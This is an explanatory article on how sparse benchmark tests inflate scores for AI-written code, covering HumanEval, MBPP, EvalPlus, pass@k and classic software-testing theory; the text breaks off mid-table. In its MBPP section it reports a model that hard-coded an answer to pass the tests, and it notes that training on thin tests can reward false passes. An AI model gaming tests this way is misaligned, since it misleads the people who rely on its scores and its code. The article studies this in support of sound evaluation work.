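# Edge-Case Failures in AI-Generated Code and How Thin Test Suites Overstate Model Quality

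## How generated code is scored, and what an edge case is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write computer programs from a description in ordinary English. Researchers measure how well they do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks, each with a few tests. The model writes a program for a task, and the researchers run it on the test inputs and count it as correct if every output is right. The tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. A program may handle ordinary inputs but fail on an empty list, a zero or a negative number. If the benchmark doesn't test such inputs, the broken program still counts as correct and the model's score is too high.

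### Two small functions

Here is a Python function that averages a list of numbers by dividing their sum by how many there are:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

A function that averages a list by dividing its sum by its length correctly returns 3 for [2, 4]. For the empty list, [], the sum and length are both 0, and Python stops with an error because it can't divide by zero.

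That failure is at least loud. A function that finds the largest number in a list can go wrong in silence:

```python
def maximum(numbers):
    best = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The loop keeps the largest number so far, starting from 0. On [1, 2, 3] the function returns 3. On [-5, -2] neither number is larger than 0, so it returns 0, which is not in the list. No error message appears, and the rest of the software uses the wrong number.

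Both functions resemble tasks in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it alongside Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. In Task 35, the program must return the largest element of a list. Its test suite, the inputs and checks that decide whether a program counts as correct, has just two inputs, according to a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. They are [1, 2, 3] and a list of positive and negative numbers whose largest is 124. The faulty function above passes both tests. In Task 4, the program must compute the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the numbers from their mean. The benchmark's own solution divides by the length of the list, so it would crash on an empty list, but none of the task's three tests uses one.

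### Edge cases and invalid inputs

An edge case is a valid input at the extreme of what a program must accept, such as zero, an empty list or a list with one element. A typical input, by contrast, is the ordinary kind that a task description gives as an example. Some edge cases are also degenerate inputs, in which the usual content is missing or trivial, such as an empty string, a null value (None in Python) or a list whose elements are all equal. The list [-5, -2] is an edge case for the maximum function because all its numbers are negative, but it isn't degenerate because its content is neither missing nor trivial.

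That definition includes only valid inputs. An input is invalid if the specification doesn't allow it, and the right response may be an error, or the specification may leave the response open. Whether [] is an edge case or an invalid input therefore depends on the task. HumanEval has examples of both. Task 12 asks for the longest string in a list and specifies None for an empty list, so a program that crashes on [] is wrong. Another task, which Chen and colleagues print in their paper, begins "Given a non-empty list of integers". A program that crashes on [] can still be correct for that task, so it would be unfair for a test to count the crash as a failure.

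Many task descriptions do not specify the correct output for an edge case. For the average of an empty list, a programmer could defend returning 0, returning None or raising an error, and a test author who insists on one of these is in effect adding to the specification. Task 21 of HumanEval allows an input that has no correct output. It asks for a function that rescales a list of at least two numbers so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The list [3.0, 3.0] meets the stated condition, but its smallest and largest elements are the same number, which cannot become both 0 and 1. The benchmark's own solution divides by zero on this input. A program's failure on the empty list or another degenerate input is therefore not enough to show that the program is wrong, and someone must also check what the task asked for.

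One way to check that a test input is valid is to write down the conditions it must meet, which programmers call contracts. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) extended HumanEval with many more tests. They wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks, as lines of code that require, for example, n > 0. They discarded any newly generated input that broke its task's contract, since even a correct program's behaviour on it would be undefined.

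Removing every invalid input from a benchmark is fair to the models, but the scores then cannot show whether a program would reject such input. *ContractEval* (2025), a benchmark of these input checks, highlights this limitation. It matters in working software because a program that accepts malformed data can pass the damage on to everything downstream. A high score on a benchmark without invalid inputs is some evidence that a model's code handles the edge cases included in the tests, but hardly any evidence that the code rejects bad input.

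### From task description to verdict

OpenAI publishes each HumanEval task as a record with a prompt, a reference solution, the test code and the name of the function to call. The prompt starts with the opening line of a Python function, which gives its name and inputs. A description of what the function should do follows, often with an example or two. The reference solution is the program the benchmark treats as correct.

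Scoring starts when software called a test harness sends the prompt to the model. EvalScope, one such harness, adds an instruction to implement the function and reply only with code. Researchers call the resulting program a sample, because the model generates text partly at random and the same prompt can produce a different program next time. The harness extracts the code from the reply, runs it on the test inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. EvalScope allows four seconds per task by default. Generated code could harm the machine it runs on, so Chen and colleagues built a sandbox, an isolated environment, to run it in.

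A program that fails one check out of ten scores the same as one that fails all ten.

In 2021, many researchers still judged a generated program by comparing its text with that of a reference solution, even though two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher for textual similarity than right ones, and they argued that researchers should run tests on the code instead, as working programmers do. They were surely right, and the question since then has been how good the tests are.

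Every test needs an oracle, which is a source of the right answer for a given input. Often a person works out the answer and writes it into the test, as in task 35, where the test for [1, 2, 3] contains the value 3. The oracle can also be the reference solution, which the harness runs on the same input. Liu and colleagues used the reference solutions because writing hundreds of expected answers for every task by hand would be impractical. This method is only as reliable as the reference solution, and they found five reference solutions in HumanEval that mishandle edge cases such as an empty list or string.

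A test can also appear to have an oracle when it has none. The first checks in HumanEval's task 33 compare the tested program's output with that of a function called sort_third, which is also the name the model must give its own function. Unless the harness has loaded another function with that name, these checks compare the program with itself.

### False passes and false rejections

A false pass is a wrong program that passes the test suite, like the maximum function that starts from 0. A false rejection is a correct program that fails the test suite, perhaps because a test has the wrong expected answer or checks for something that isn't in the description.

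A faulty program can pass a test suite even when the suite includes an input that the program handles wrongly. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program's output differs from a correct program's output on the same input. It detects the fault only if the faulty output also differs from the oracle's answer. The input [-5, -2] triggers the fault in the maximum function, but if the tester got the expected value by running that same function, the check compares 0 with 0 and the program passes. Adding edge cases to a test suite therefore helps only to the extent that their expected outputs are correct.

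The terms "false positive" and "false negative" have opposite meanings in different sources. Liu and colleagues count a test's apparent discovery of a bug as a positive, so their "false-positives" are mistaken alarms about code that may be fine. EvalScope's *HumanEvalPlus*, a documentation page about the extended benchmark that Liu and colleagues built, describes the benchmark as a remedy for a high rate of false positives, meaning wrong programs that pass. The terms "false pass" and "false rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

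### What HumanEval and MBPP test

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's tasks by hand because the public code they used to train Codex already contained solutions to many existing problems. They report an average of 7.7 tests per task. Liu and colleagues counted an average of 9.6, with a median of 7 and a range from 1 to 105. Much of the gap between the two averages probably comes from different ways of counting, since four tasks each run about a hundred random checks in a loop, and Liu and colleagues' average falls to 7.3 without them. Task 34, which asks for the distinct elements of a list in sorted order, has only one test, a list of nine numbers.

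HumanEval tests edge cases, but inconsistently. Among its first 100 tasks, in the Hugging Face copy, at least 30 have a test with an empty list or an empty string. The suite for task 12 checks that the longest string in [] is None, and the suite for task 8 checks that the sum and product of an empty list are 0 and 1. Other tasks test zero or a list with one element. Many of the test suites contain the comment "Check some edge cases that are easy to work out by hand", apparently from a shared template. In task 85, which asks for a sum of certain even numbers in a list, the suite ends with that comment, and the tests that should follow it are missing.

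The other early benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), has even thinner tests. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of 974 tasks written by crowdworkers at Google with basic knowledge of Python. For each task, a worker wrote a short problem statement, a solution and three tests. The median solution is five lines long. The standard prompt includes all three tests, so the model is given the exact checks its program must pass.

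The model very occasionally exploited the small number of test cases. One task asks whether a number is a Woodall number, a member of the sequence 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on. Of the three numbers in the tests, only 383 belongs to the sequence, and the model wrote a function that returns True for 383 and False for everything else.

A less blatant case is MBPP's task 11, which asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. Every solution from the best model passed the three tests, but every passing solution that Austin and colleagues looked at was wrong, because it deleted all occurrences of the character. The tests missed the error because the character never appears more than twice in their strings. Austin and colleagues wrote two harder tests, one with a string in which the character appears many times and one with an empty string.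 Only the first exposes the fault, because deleting all occurrences of a character from an empty string correctly gives an empty string.

They then wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model had solved 33 of these under the ordinary tests, but only 29 when it also had to pass the harder ones. From this they estimated that about 12% of the problems they had counted as solved would fail harder tests. That estimate rests on a difference of only four problems. It is also a share of problems rather than of individual programs, because they drew 80 samples per problem and counted the problem as solved if any one of them passed. They do not report how many of the four failures came from empty or otherwise degenerate inputs, and these can't be assumed to be the cause, since task 11 shows that a missing test need not be an edge-case test.

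### The pass@k score

Counting a problem as solved when any one of several samples passes makes the result depend on how many samples one draws. The usual way to report this is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. One could draw k programs for each task and see, but the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of programs, count the number c that pass, and compute

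pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked at random from the n, all come from the n − c that failed. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all tasks.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a task and 3 of them pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 0.3, which is the share that passed. For k = 2 there are 45 possible pairs, and 21 of them consist of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, about 0.53. For k = 5 it is 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. Chen and colleagues reject a simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.3)^k, which gives 0.51 for k = 2, because it is biased.

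Scores depend heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per task and 70.2% with 100. A score for large k overstates a model's practical performance in one respect, because it is equivalent to using the tests to pick the best of the k programs, and people who ask a model for code usually don't have such tests.

In the formula, c counts every program that passed the tests, including any that are wrong. If one of the three passing programs in the example is a false pass, the true figure for k = 5 is 0.78, not 0.92. With the 200 samples per task that Chen and colleagues drew, a single false pass gives a task a pass@100 of 0.5 even if the model never solved it.

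## Why leaving out a test raises the score

A program counts as correct only if it passes every test. When a test is removed, every program that passed before still passes, and some that failed may now pass, so each model's score stays the same or rises. The increase depends on how many wrong programs only that test would have caught.

### The size of the error

Suppose a model answers the same task many times. Let c now be the share of its programs that are correct, and f the share that are wrong but pass the tests. If the tests reject no correct program, the reported score is c + f, which is too high by f.

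With several samples per task the error is no longer simply f. One sample fails the tests with probability 1 − c − f, and k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − c − f)^k. So the two figures are

reported pass@k = 1 − (1 − c − f)^k

true pass@k = 1 − (1 − c)^k

Chen and colleagues rejected a formula of this shape for estimating pass@k from a small sample, but here c and f are the exact shares, so the formula is exact too. Take a hard task on which 2% of the programs are correct and another 2% are false passes:

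| k | Reported pass@k | True pass@k | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 33.5% | 18.3% | 15.2 |
| 100 | 98.3% | 86.7% | 11.6 |

The gap between the reported and true scores widens at first because each extra sample is another chance of a false pass. It peaks at about 25 points near k = 34, then narrows because both scores approach 100%. On a task the model can't do at all, the gap never narrows, because the true score stays at zero while the reported score climbs. Scores for large k on hard tasks should therefore be trusted least.

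### How two models swap places

If every model had the same f, all the scores at k = 1 would be too high by the same amount and the ranking would still be right. When f differs between models, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose 70% of model A's programs are correct and 12% are false passes, while the figures for model B are 75% and 4%. A then scores 82% and B scores 79%, although B's true score is five points higher than A's.

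In general, a better model B falls behind A in the reported scores when

f_A − f_B > c_B − c_A

that is, when the difference in false passes exceeds the difference in correct programs. Near the top of a ranking, where a point or two separates the models, a small difference in f is enough. Liu and colleagues saw such swaps when they retested models with more inputs. One would also expect f to be larger for a model whose training rewarded it for passing similarly thin tests, because the reward for a false pass is the same as for a correct program.

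### More tests of the same kind

A cinema charges half price for children under 12, and a model writes this function to decide who gets it:

```python
def half_price(age):
    return age <= 12
```

The comparison should be age < 12. Of the whole-number ages from 0 to 99, the function gets exactly one wrong, so a tester who picks an age at random has a 1% chance of exposing the fault. If a fault shows on a share q of the inputs that the test writer draws from, n independent tests all miss it with probability

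(1 − q)^n

If a fault shows on 1% of inputs (q = 0.01), ten tests miss it about 90% of the time. With 764 tests, the average per task in the extended HumanEval that Liu and colleagues built, the chance of missing it is below 0.1%. A few tests are enough to catch faults that show on a third or a half of all inputs, so the remaining false passes come mostly from faults that show on few inputs.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, use this formula to calculate how little passing tests prove. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million successful tests on inputs drawn from real use. By the same formula, ten successful tests give 99% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 37%.

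This assumes that q is greater than zero. Suppose a task defines the average of an empty list as 0, and a test writer draws random lists of one to twenty numbers. The averaging function crashes on [], but the writer never draws [], so q is 0 and (1 − q)^n is 1 however many random tests the writer runs. Deliberately adding one test with [] would expose the crash.

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, call a rule for choosing tests *reliable* if the program either passes every test set the rule permits or fails every one. They call the rule *valid* if, for any error in the program, it permits at least one test set that reveals the error. Consider an averaging function that fails only on the empty list. "Choose ten non-empty lists" is reliable because the function passes every such set, but it isn't valid because none of those sets reveals the error. "Choose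 any ten lists" is valid but not reliable, because the function fails the sets that contain [] and passes the others.

They then prove that a program is correct if it passes one test set chosen by a rule that is both reliable and valid. If the program had an error, validity means it would fail some test set the rule permits, and reliability means it would then fail all of them, including the one it passed. They admit that the theorem isn't deep. Showing that a rule has both properties amounts to proving the program correct, so testers can rarely do it in practice.

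Their main example is a program for breaking text into lines, which Peter Naur published in 1969 along with an informal proof. Goodenough and Gerhart found at least seven problems in it. They judged that running the program on ordinary text, like Naur's own illustration, would have revealed four of them. The other three appear only when the first word is exactly as long as a line, the text begins with a blank, or there are two blanks in a row. Two blanks in a row enclose a word of length zero, and Naur had overlooked such words in the program, the description of its input and the proof. His suggested test data also seem to have left them out, so no number of similar tests would have revealed the problem. In 1971, London corrected four of the seven problems and offered a proof that his version was correct, but that version still did not handle two blanks in a row.

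### Why coverage does not reveal the gap

Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests execute. A branch is one outcome of a decision, such as the "true" outcome of an if. The averaging function has one line in its body and no decisions, so the single test [2, 4] gives it full line and branch coverage. The maximum function that starts from 0 contains an if, and the list [3, 1] makes its condition true once and false once, yet the function still returns the right answer.

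Goodenough and Gerhart explain that a tester can run every path in a program without noticing that one is missing, such as a check for a zero divisor. Such omissions are apparently common. Glass (1981), in *Persistent Software Errors*, analysed problem reports from large software projects and found that most of the errors that survived until late in development were omitted logic, meaning the code was less complex than the problem required.

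Finer measures of coverage have the same limit. Rapps and Weyuker (1985), in *Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information*, considered the order in which a program's steps run inadequate on its own, and proposed that tests also follow each value from where the program sets it to where the program uses it. For the averaging function, a test with any non-empty list meets that standard. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, similarly criticize line coverage as a measure of model-written tests, because ordinary inputs can score as well as boundary inputs if they run the same lines.

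Coverage helps when the program has separate code for the edge case. If the averaging function began with a line that returns 0 for an empty list, the test [2, 4] would leave that line unexecuted and a coverage report would flag it. So measuring coverage on a benchmark's reference solution reveals a missing empty-list test only if that solution treats the empty list separately. HumanEval's reference solution for the mean absolute deviation has no separate code for an empty list.

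### Choosing inputs on purpose

Testers can instead choose inputs where they expect faults. In boundary-value analysis, the tester divides the inputs into groups whose members the program should treat alike, then tests values at and around the edges of each group. For the cinema, the groups are ages below 12 and ages 12 and up, and the tests are 11, 12 and 13. Those three tests are certain to expose the fault, which ten random ages would probably miss. This method is based on the assumption that programmers tend to get the general rule right and the dividing line wrong, for example by writing <= for <. It works less well for a fault in the middle of a group, such as a formula that fails on one arbitrary age.

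A tester also has to find the groups, and can easily overlook some when working from an English description. *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) gives a procedure for finding them. The tester reads the specification and lists every property of the input that could affect the program's behaviour. These properties are called categories. The tester then splits each category into choices, and a tool combines the choices into descriptions of test cases. For a sorting program, one category is the size of the array, and its choices are 0, 1, 2 to 100, and more than 100. Sizes 0 and 1 are separate choices so that the tests are sure to include them. Sizes 2 to 100 share a choice because the tester believes that any size in that range is as good a test as any other.

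Their longer example is a command that finds a pattern in a file. Its seven categories include the length of the pattern, with "empty" as a choice, and whether the pattern contains blanks. There are 1,944 combinations, but many are impossible, such as an empty pattern that contains several blanks. Constraints that rule out such contradictions cut the number to 678. Ostrand and Balcer then marked some choices as errors that need only one test each, which left 125. Marking others as special cases that also need only one test each left 40. That last step depends on judging where combinations matter, and a wrong judgement leaves a combination that matters untested.

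They applied the method to 91 procedures of a real system, wrote 1,022 test cases and found 39 bugs. An independent group then tested the same software, reported 61 more problems and classed 19 of them as implementation faults. The method had therefore missed about a third of the 58 bugs known by then. They also did not compare it with 1,022 tests chosen some other way.

Whether the tests catch a fault depends on which categories the tester lists. A tester who lists "size of the list" for the maximum function will test an empty list and a single element. If the tester doesn't also list the sign of the numbers, [1, 2, 3] and [-5, -2] fall under the same choices, so the tester may try only one of them and miss the fault.

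### Does dividing the inputs beat drawing them at random?

Partition testing, which divides inputs into groups and tests each group, showed little benefit in simulations, which surprised researchers because the method seems so sensible. Hamlet and Taylor recount that Duran and Ntafos compared it in 1984 with the same number of inputs drawn at random. Their model had 25 or 50 groups, and each group had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. One test per group did only slightly better than random tests. On average, 32 random tests matched 25 partition tests, and random tests take less work because nobody has to think up the groups.

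Suppose a program's inputs fall into K groups, a random input is equally likely to land in any of them, and the program fails on every input in one group and on none elsewhere. Partition testing, with one test per group, is certain to find the fault. K random tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K, which is 65% for ten groups and approaches about 63% as K grows. Random testing is therefore almost two thirds as effective, even under assumptions that strongly favor partition testing. When Hamlet and Taylor varied the numbers in the model of Duran and Ntafos, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

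The crucial assumption is that random inputs reach the failing group reasonably often. Hamlet and Taylor then simulated failures in groups that random inputs rarely hit. With 24 such groups and a low overall failure rate, partition testing was clearly better if each group had at least a 1% chance of failing on all its inputs. If the chance was 0.1%, random testing was significantly better, because most of the partition tests went to groups with no failures. They concluded that partition testing does better only when it directs extra tests to inputs on which the program is likely to fail.

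Edge cases fit that description fairly well. The empty list is a group with a single member, random inputs seldom or never reach it, and programmers are known to forget it. Testing it separately is worth the effort, while dividing lists by whether their third element is odd probably isn't. Hamlet and Taylor recommend a similar approach called "suspicion testing", in which the tester spends most effort on the parts of a program that are likely to fail, such as a routine written by the least experienced programmer or one that has failed before.

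Random testing is usually more practical in benchmarks than elsewhere because a benchmark has a reference solution, which can supply the correct outputs for any number of random inputs with almost no effort. Hamlet and Taylor thought very large random test sets impractical in most software because no machine could check whether the outputs were right. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines how much efficiency a tool loses when it spends longer analysing a program to find more effective inputs. The builder of a benchmark of short functions rarely has to choose between the two approaches, since it is practical to run thousands of random inputs and a handful of deliberate ones.

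Hamlet and Taylor also object that tests made of peculiar inputs are good for finding faults but can't measure how often a program fails in practice, because they don't resemble daily use. If a program fails on [], a benchmark may correctly mark it wrong under the specification, but the program's users may still hardly ever encounter the failure.

### Planting faults

Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. The tester makes small changes to a correct program, one at a time, and runs the tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. If any test gives a different output on the mutant than on the original, the tests have "killed" the mutant.

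A correct maximum function starts from the first number in the list. One natural mutant, the faulty function from before, starts from 0 instead. Both versions return 3 on the test [1, 2, 3], so the mutant survives. Unlike a coverage measurement, the surviving mutant gives the tester a reason to look for an input on which the two versions differ, such as a list of negative numbers.

Real mistakes are more varied than one-word changes, so the method needs two assumptions. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that a programmer who understood the task has written a program that is correct or close to correct (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980, *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*). The second, the coupling effect, is that tests that uncover simple errors also tend to uncover much more complex ones (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978, *Hints on Test Data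 Selection*).

The coupling effect rests partly on proof and partly on experience. Budd and colleagues proved a version of it for decision tables, which list the actions to take under each combination of conditions. If the tests kill every mutant made by changing one "don't care" entry in a table, they also distinguish that table from every other table with the same conditions and actions. The proof requires each rule to have its own set of actions. Without that requirement the result fails, and Budd and colleagues give two small tables as a counterexample. The tables agree on a set of inputs that kills all the mutants of one of them, but they differ on another input. For programs in general, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce accept in *The Theory of Composite Faults* that experiments support the effect, but they describe its theory as incomplete.

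Both assumptions look weaker for generated code. A benchmark builder plants faults in the reference solution, but the model writes its own program from the description and may use a different algorithm, so its mistakes needn't resemble small edits to the reference. Hamidi and colleagues report that planted faults do not couple with the faults that models produce. Mutation testing, like coverage, also depends on which lines the reference solution contains. If the reference has a line that handles the empty list, deleting it gives a mutant that only [] can kill. Without that line, a test suite may be able to kill every mutant without including an empty list.

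### Stating properties

The last approach changes how a test decides whether the output is right. In property-based testing, the programmer writes down a property that should hold for every valid input, and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced such a tool for the programming language Haskell. One of the paper's example properties is that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. For the maximum function, a suitable property is that the result is in the list and no element is larger. On [-5, -2] the faulty function returns 0, which isn't in the list, so the test fails even though nobody worked out the expected answer.

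The inputs still have to include such a list, and here the tester controls q. Claessen and Hughes show a list generator that, at each step, has a one-in-five chance of stopping and otherwise adds an element. One list in five is therefore empty, and the average length is four. Another of their generators draws whole numbers from −20 to 20. If a tester fills the lists with these numbers, about 13% of the lists are non-empty and entirely negative, and the tool's default of 100 tests would miss the fault in the maximum function about once in a million runs. If the numbers were drawn from 1 to 100 instead, the tests would miss the fault every time.

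Generators can also produce too many edge cases. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list by generating random lists and discarding the unsorted ones. All 100 tests passed, but in 43 of them the list was empty. In another run, only 19 of the 100 lists had more than one element. Every list of length 0 or 1 is sorted, but only half the lists of length 2 are, so they had discarded most of the longer lists. They point out that it is easy to write a faulty insertion function that works on lists of at most one element. They solved the problem with a generator that builds sorted lists directly, and they advise testers to check the generated data before trusting the result.

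QuickCheck starts with small inputs and gradually increases their size, partly because a small failing example is easier to find that way. Daniel Jackson, who created the software-modelling language Alloy, made a stronger assumption, which he called the small scope hypothesis, that most bugs show up on some small input, so a tester can catch them by trying every input up to a modest size. The hypothesis holds for the short functions discussed so far. Only 13 lists have at most two elements drawn from −1, 0 and 1, and they include [], which crashes the averaging function, [-1], which exposes the bug in the maximum function, and [0, 0], on which HumanEval's rescaling solution divides by zero. The MBPP programs that deleted every occurrence of a character instead of only the first and last would fail on "aaa". But some faults appear only on larger inputs. If a sorting program allocates memory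 in blocks of 256, Ostrand and Balcer suggest testing arrays of exactly 256 elements and of sizes just below and above that. A list of two or three elements would not reveal a mistake in how the program handles that boundary.

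## Retesting short functions with many more inputs

Liu and colleagues measured false passes in 2023. They had 26 language models write programs for HumanEval and ran the programs on the original tests, then on about 80 times as many. They named their tool EvalPlus and the extended benchmark HumanEval+. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, scored 88.4% on the original tests and 76.2% on HumanEval+. The models are long out of date, but researchers still cite the experiment as evidence that thin tests inflate scores, often without saying what kind of mistakes the extra tests caught.

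### How EvalPlus makes inputs

For each task, Liu and colleagues first asked ChatGPT for test inputs. Each prompt contained the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and an instruction, such as to write corner cases in the same format. Three such prompts produced about 30 inputs per task, which they call seeds. ChatGPT was useful because some tasks accept only inputs with a particular structure, such as palindromes, which a random generator would almost never produce. But it was too slow and expensive to use for writing thousands of inputs.

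A simple program made the rest by altering the seeds. It picks an input at random from a pool, makes a small change that suits the input's type and adds the result to the pool, so changes build up. A number goes up or down by one. A string loses, repeats or changes a piece of its text. A list can lose an item, repeat one, gain one or have one altered, so [6, 8, 1] can become [6, 1], then [6], then []. Liu and colleagues call this type-aware mutation. It changes the inputs, whereas mutation testing changes the program. They allowed an hour per task and aimed for 1,000 new inputs for each. The average task ended up with 764.1 tests, but at least one has only 12.

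These rules reach some edge cases much more easily than others. A list of three items becomes empty after three deletions. Zero is one step from 1 but a thousand steps from 1,000. No rule turns another value into None, so a null input can only come from a seed. Asking ChatGPT for corner cases therefore matters more than the 30 inputs it produced, out of several hundred, would suggest.

The hand-written input contracts then filter these inputs. A contract can discard legitimate edge cases if it is too strict, or let in invalid inputs if it is too loose. Writing the contracts correctly took several attempts. According to its release notes, the EvalPlus project has since corrected the contracts, inputs or reference solutions of nearly twenty HumanEval+ tasks, including task 35, which asks for the maximum of a list.

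### What counts as a wrong answer

Liu and colleagues rewrote all of HumanEval's reference solutions because they found more than a tenth of the originals were faulty. EvalPlus compares each program's outputs with those of the new solutions, a method called differential testing. The outputs must match exactly, except for decimal numbers, which may differ by a tiny amount.

The program must also finish each test within four times the reference solution's time, or within 200 milliseconds if that is longer. HumanEval had allowed three seconds for a task's whole test suite, so a correct but slow program can pass HumanEval and fail HumanEval+. In slides for a 2023 conference talk, Liu and colleagues name three tasks on Fibonacci-like sequences where models wrote a slow recursion that recomputes the same values. They do not report how much of the overall fall in scores came from slowness, so the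 difference between the two scores is only roughly the share of programs that give wrong answers.

### How far the scores fell

The table shows scores for one program per task, which the model wrote by always choosing the most likely next piece of text (greedy decoding). The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Tasks lost, of 164 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
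| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 | 13% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 | 12% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 | 6% |
| InCoder-6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 6 | 23% |

People usually quote this study's largest relative falls, which are 23.1% with greedy decoding and, for randomly sampled programs, 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. These are easy to mistake for percentage points. The 23.1% fall was for InCoder-6.7B, a small early model that went from 26 solved tasks to 20, a fall of 3.7 percentage points. GPT-4 lost more than three times as many tasks, but its relative fall was smaller because it had solved many more to begin with.

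For the same reason, the size of the drop is a poor measure of how rigorous a model's code is. A model that solves no tasks has no drop, yet the EvalPlus project advises users to read a small drop as a sign of rigorous code and a big one as a sign of fragile code. The comparison is more informative between models with similar starting scores. ChatGPT and Phind-CodeLlama, an open model specialised in code, started within two points of each other, but ChatGPT lost 16 tasks and Phind-CodeLlama lost seven.

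That difference changed the ranking. On HumanEval, ChatGPT tied with one open model, WizardCoder-CodeLlama, and led another, Phind-CodeLlama. On HumanEval+, both scored higher than ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that thin tests can misrank models. The principle is sound, but this example is weaker than it looks, because WizardCoder-CodeLlama leads ChatGPT by only two tasks on HumanEval+. With randomly sampled programs instead of greedy ones, the order at pass@1 on both sets of tests is, from highest to lowest, Phind-CodeLlama, ChatGPT, WizardCoder-CodeLlama. At pass@100, WizardCoder-CodeLlama is half a point ahead of ChatGPT on HumanEval and about two points behind on HumanEval+, so the extra tests favour ChatGPT. Models this close together can swap places for many reasons, including how the programs are sampled.

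The gap also changes with the number of samples, much as the pass@k formulas predict. For ChatGPT, it shrank from 6.9 points at pass@1 to 2.9 at pass@100, where both scores were above 90%. For CodeGen-2B, a far weaker model, it grew from 3.3 points to 11.0.

### What the extra inputs caught

The average pass rate fell on 156 of the 164 tasks, so false passes were not confined to a few badly tested ones. Liu and colleagues do not sort the failing programs by cause. Their main example has nothing to do with an empty list, even though the task takes two lists. Task 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program, with shorter names, was:

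```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = list(set(a) & set(b))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The third line sorts the elements correctly, but the last line converts the list to a set and back, and a Python set doesn't keep its elements in order. For [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1], the function returns [8, 1, 6]. HumanEval's tests include a pair in which one list is empty, and the program handles it correctly. It also returns [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] correctly, by luck. In the standard version of Python, a small set places a whole number according to its remainder after division by 8, so numbers from 0 to 7 come out in order, while 8 has remainder 0 and comes out before 1. The fault affects a great many ordinary lists, and a few more typical inputs with larger numbers would have exposed it.

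Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the original reference solutions, or 11% of the benchmark, by comparing them with their own. Five mishandled edge cases, ten had wrong logic and three were too slow. The paper breaks down faults by kind only for these solutions, which people wrote. If model-written programs failed in the same proportions, edge cases would account for a little over a quarter of the failures. That estimate is unreliable, since 18 is a small number and models may well make different mistakes.

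One of the ten logic faults is in task 124, which checks whether a date is valid. For the short months, the solution tests a condition of the form

`month in (4, 6, 9, 11) and day < 1 or day > 30`

and rejects the date if it is true. Python groups the "and" before the "or", so the condition is true for any day above 30 in any month. The solution therefore rejects 31 December 1999. A pair of brackets would fix it. HumanEval's own tests had missed this, so they cannot have included a valid date on the 31st. The 31st is an edge case, because it is the last day a month can have, but it is not a degenerate input. A tester who thought only of empty strings and missing values would not have found the fault.

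Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, reran the extended tests on HumanEval's original solutions and counted 21 failures. They set aside five because the task descriptions were too ambiguous to determine the correct behaviour. The other 16 involved boundary values, speed or particular arrangements of the input. Some are edge cases in a strict sense. Task 150 returns one value if a number is prime and another if it is not, and the solution treats zero and negative numbers as prime. Task 49 asks for the remainder of 2ⁿ divided by p, and the solution is wrong when n is 0 and p is 1. Others are less obviously about extremes. The solution to task 95, which checks whether all the keys of a dictionary have the same letter case, stops checking after the second key. The solution to task 140, which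 replaces spaces with underscores, writes one underscore for two spaces at the end of a string.

The five ambiguous tasks, nearly a quarter of the 21 failures, are also a reason for caution about the headline scores. A model's program can fail such a task because it follows a different interpretation of the description.

### Which extra tests did the work

Running 764 tests per task takes time, so Liu and colleagues looked for a smaller set that would catch nearly as much. They kept HumanEval's own tests and added new ones only as needed to meet one of three goals. The first was to execute every branch of the reference solution that the full set executes. The second was to kill every mutant that the full set kills. The third was to catch every wrong program written by other models. They excluded programs from the model under evaluation so that its own mistakes didn't affect which tests were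 chosen.

| Tests used | Tests per task | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
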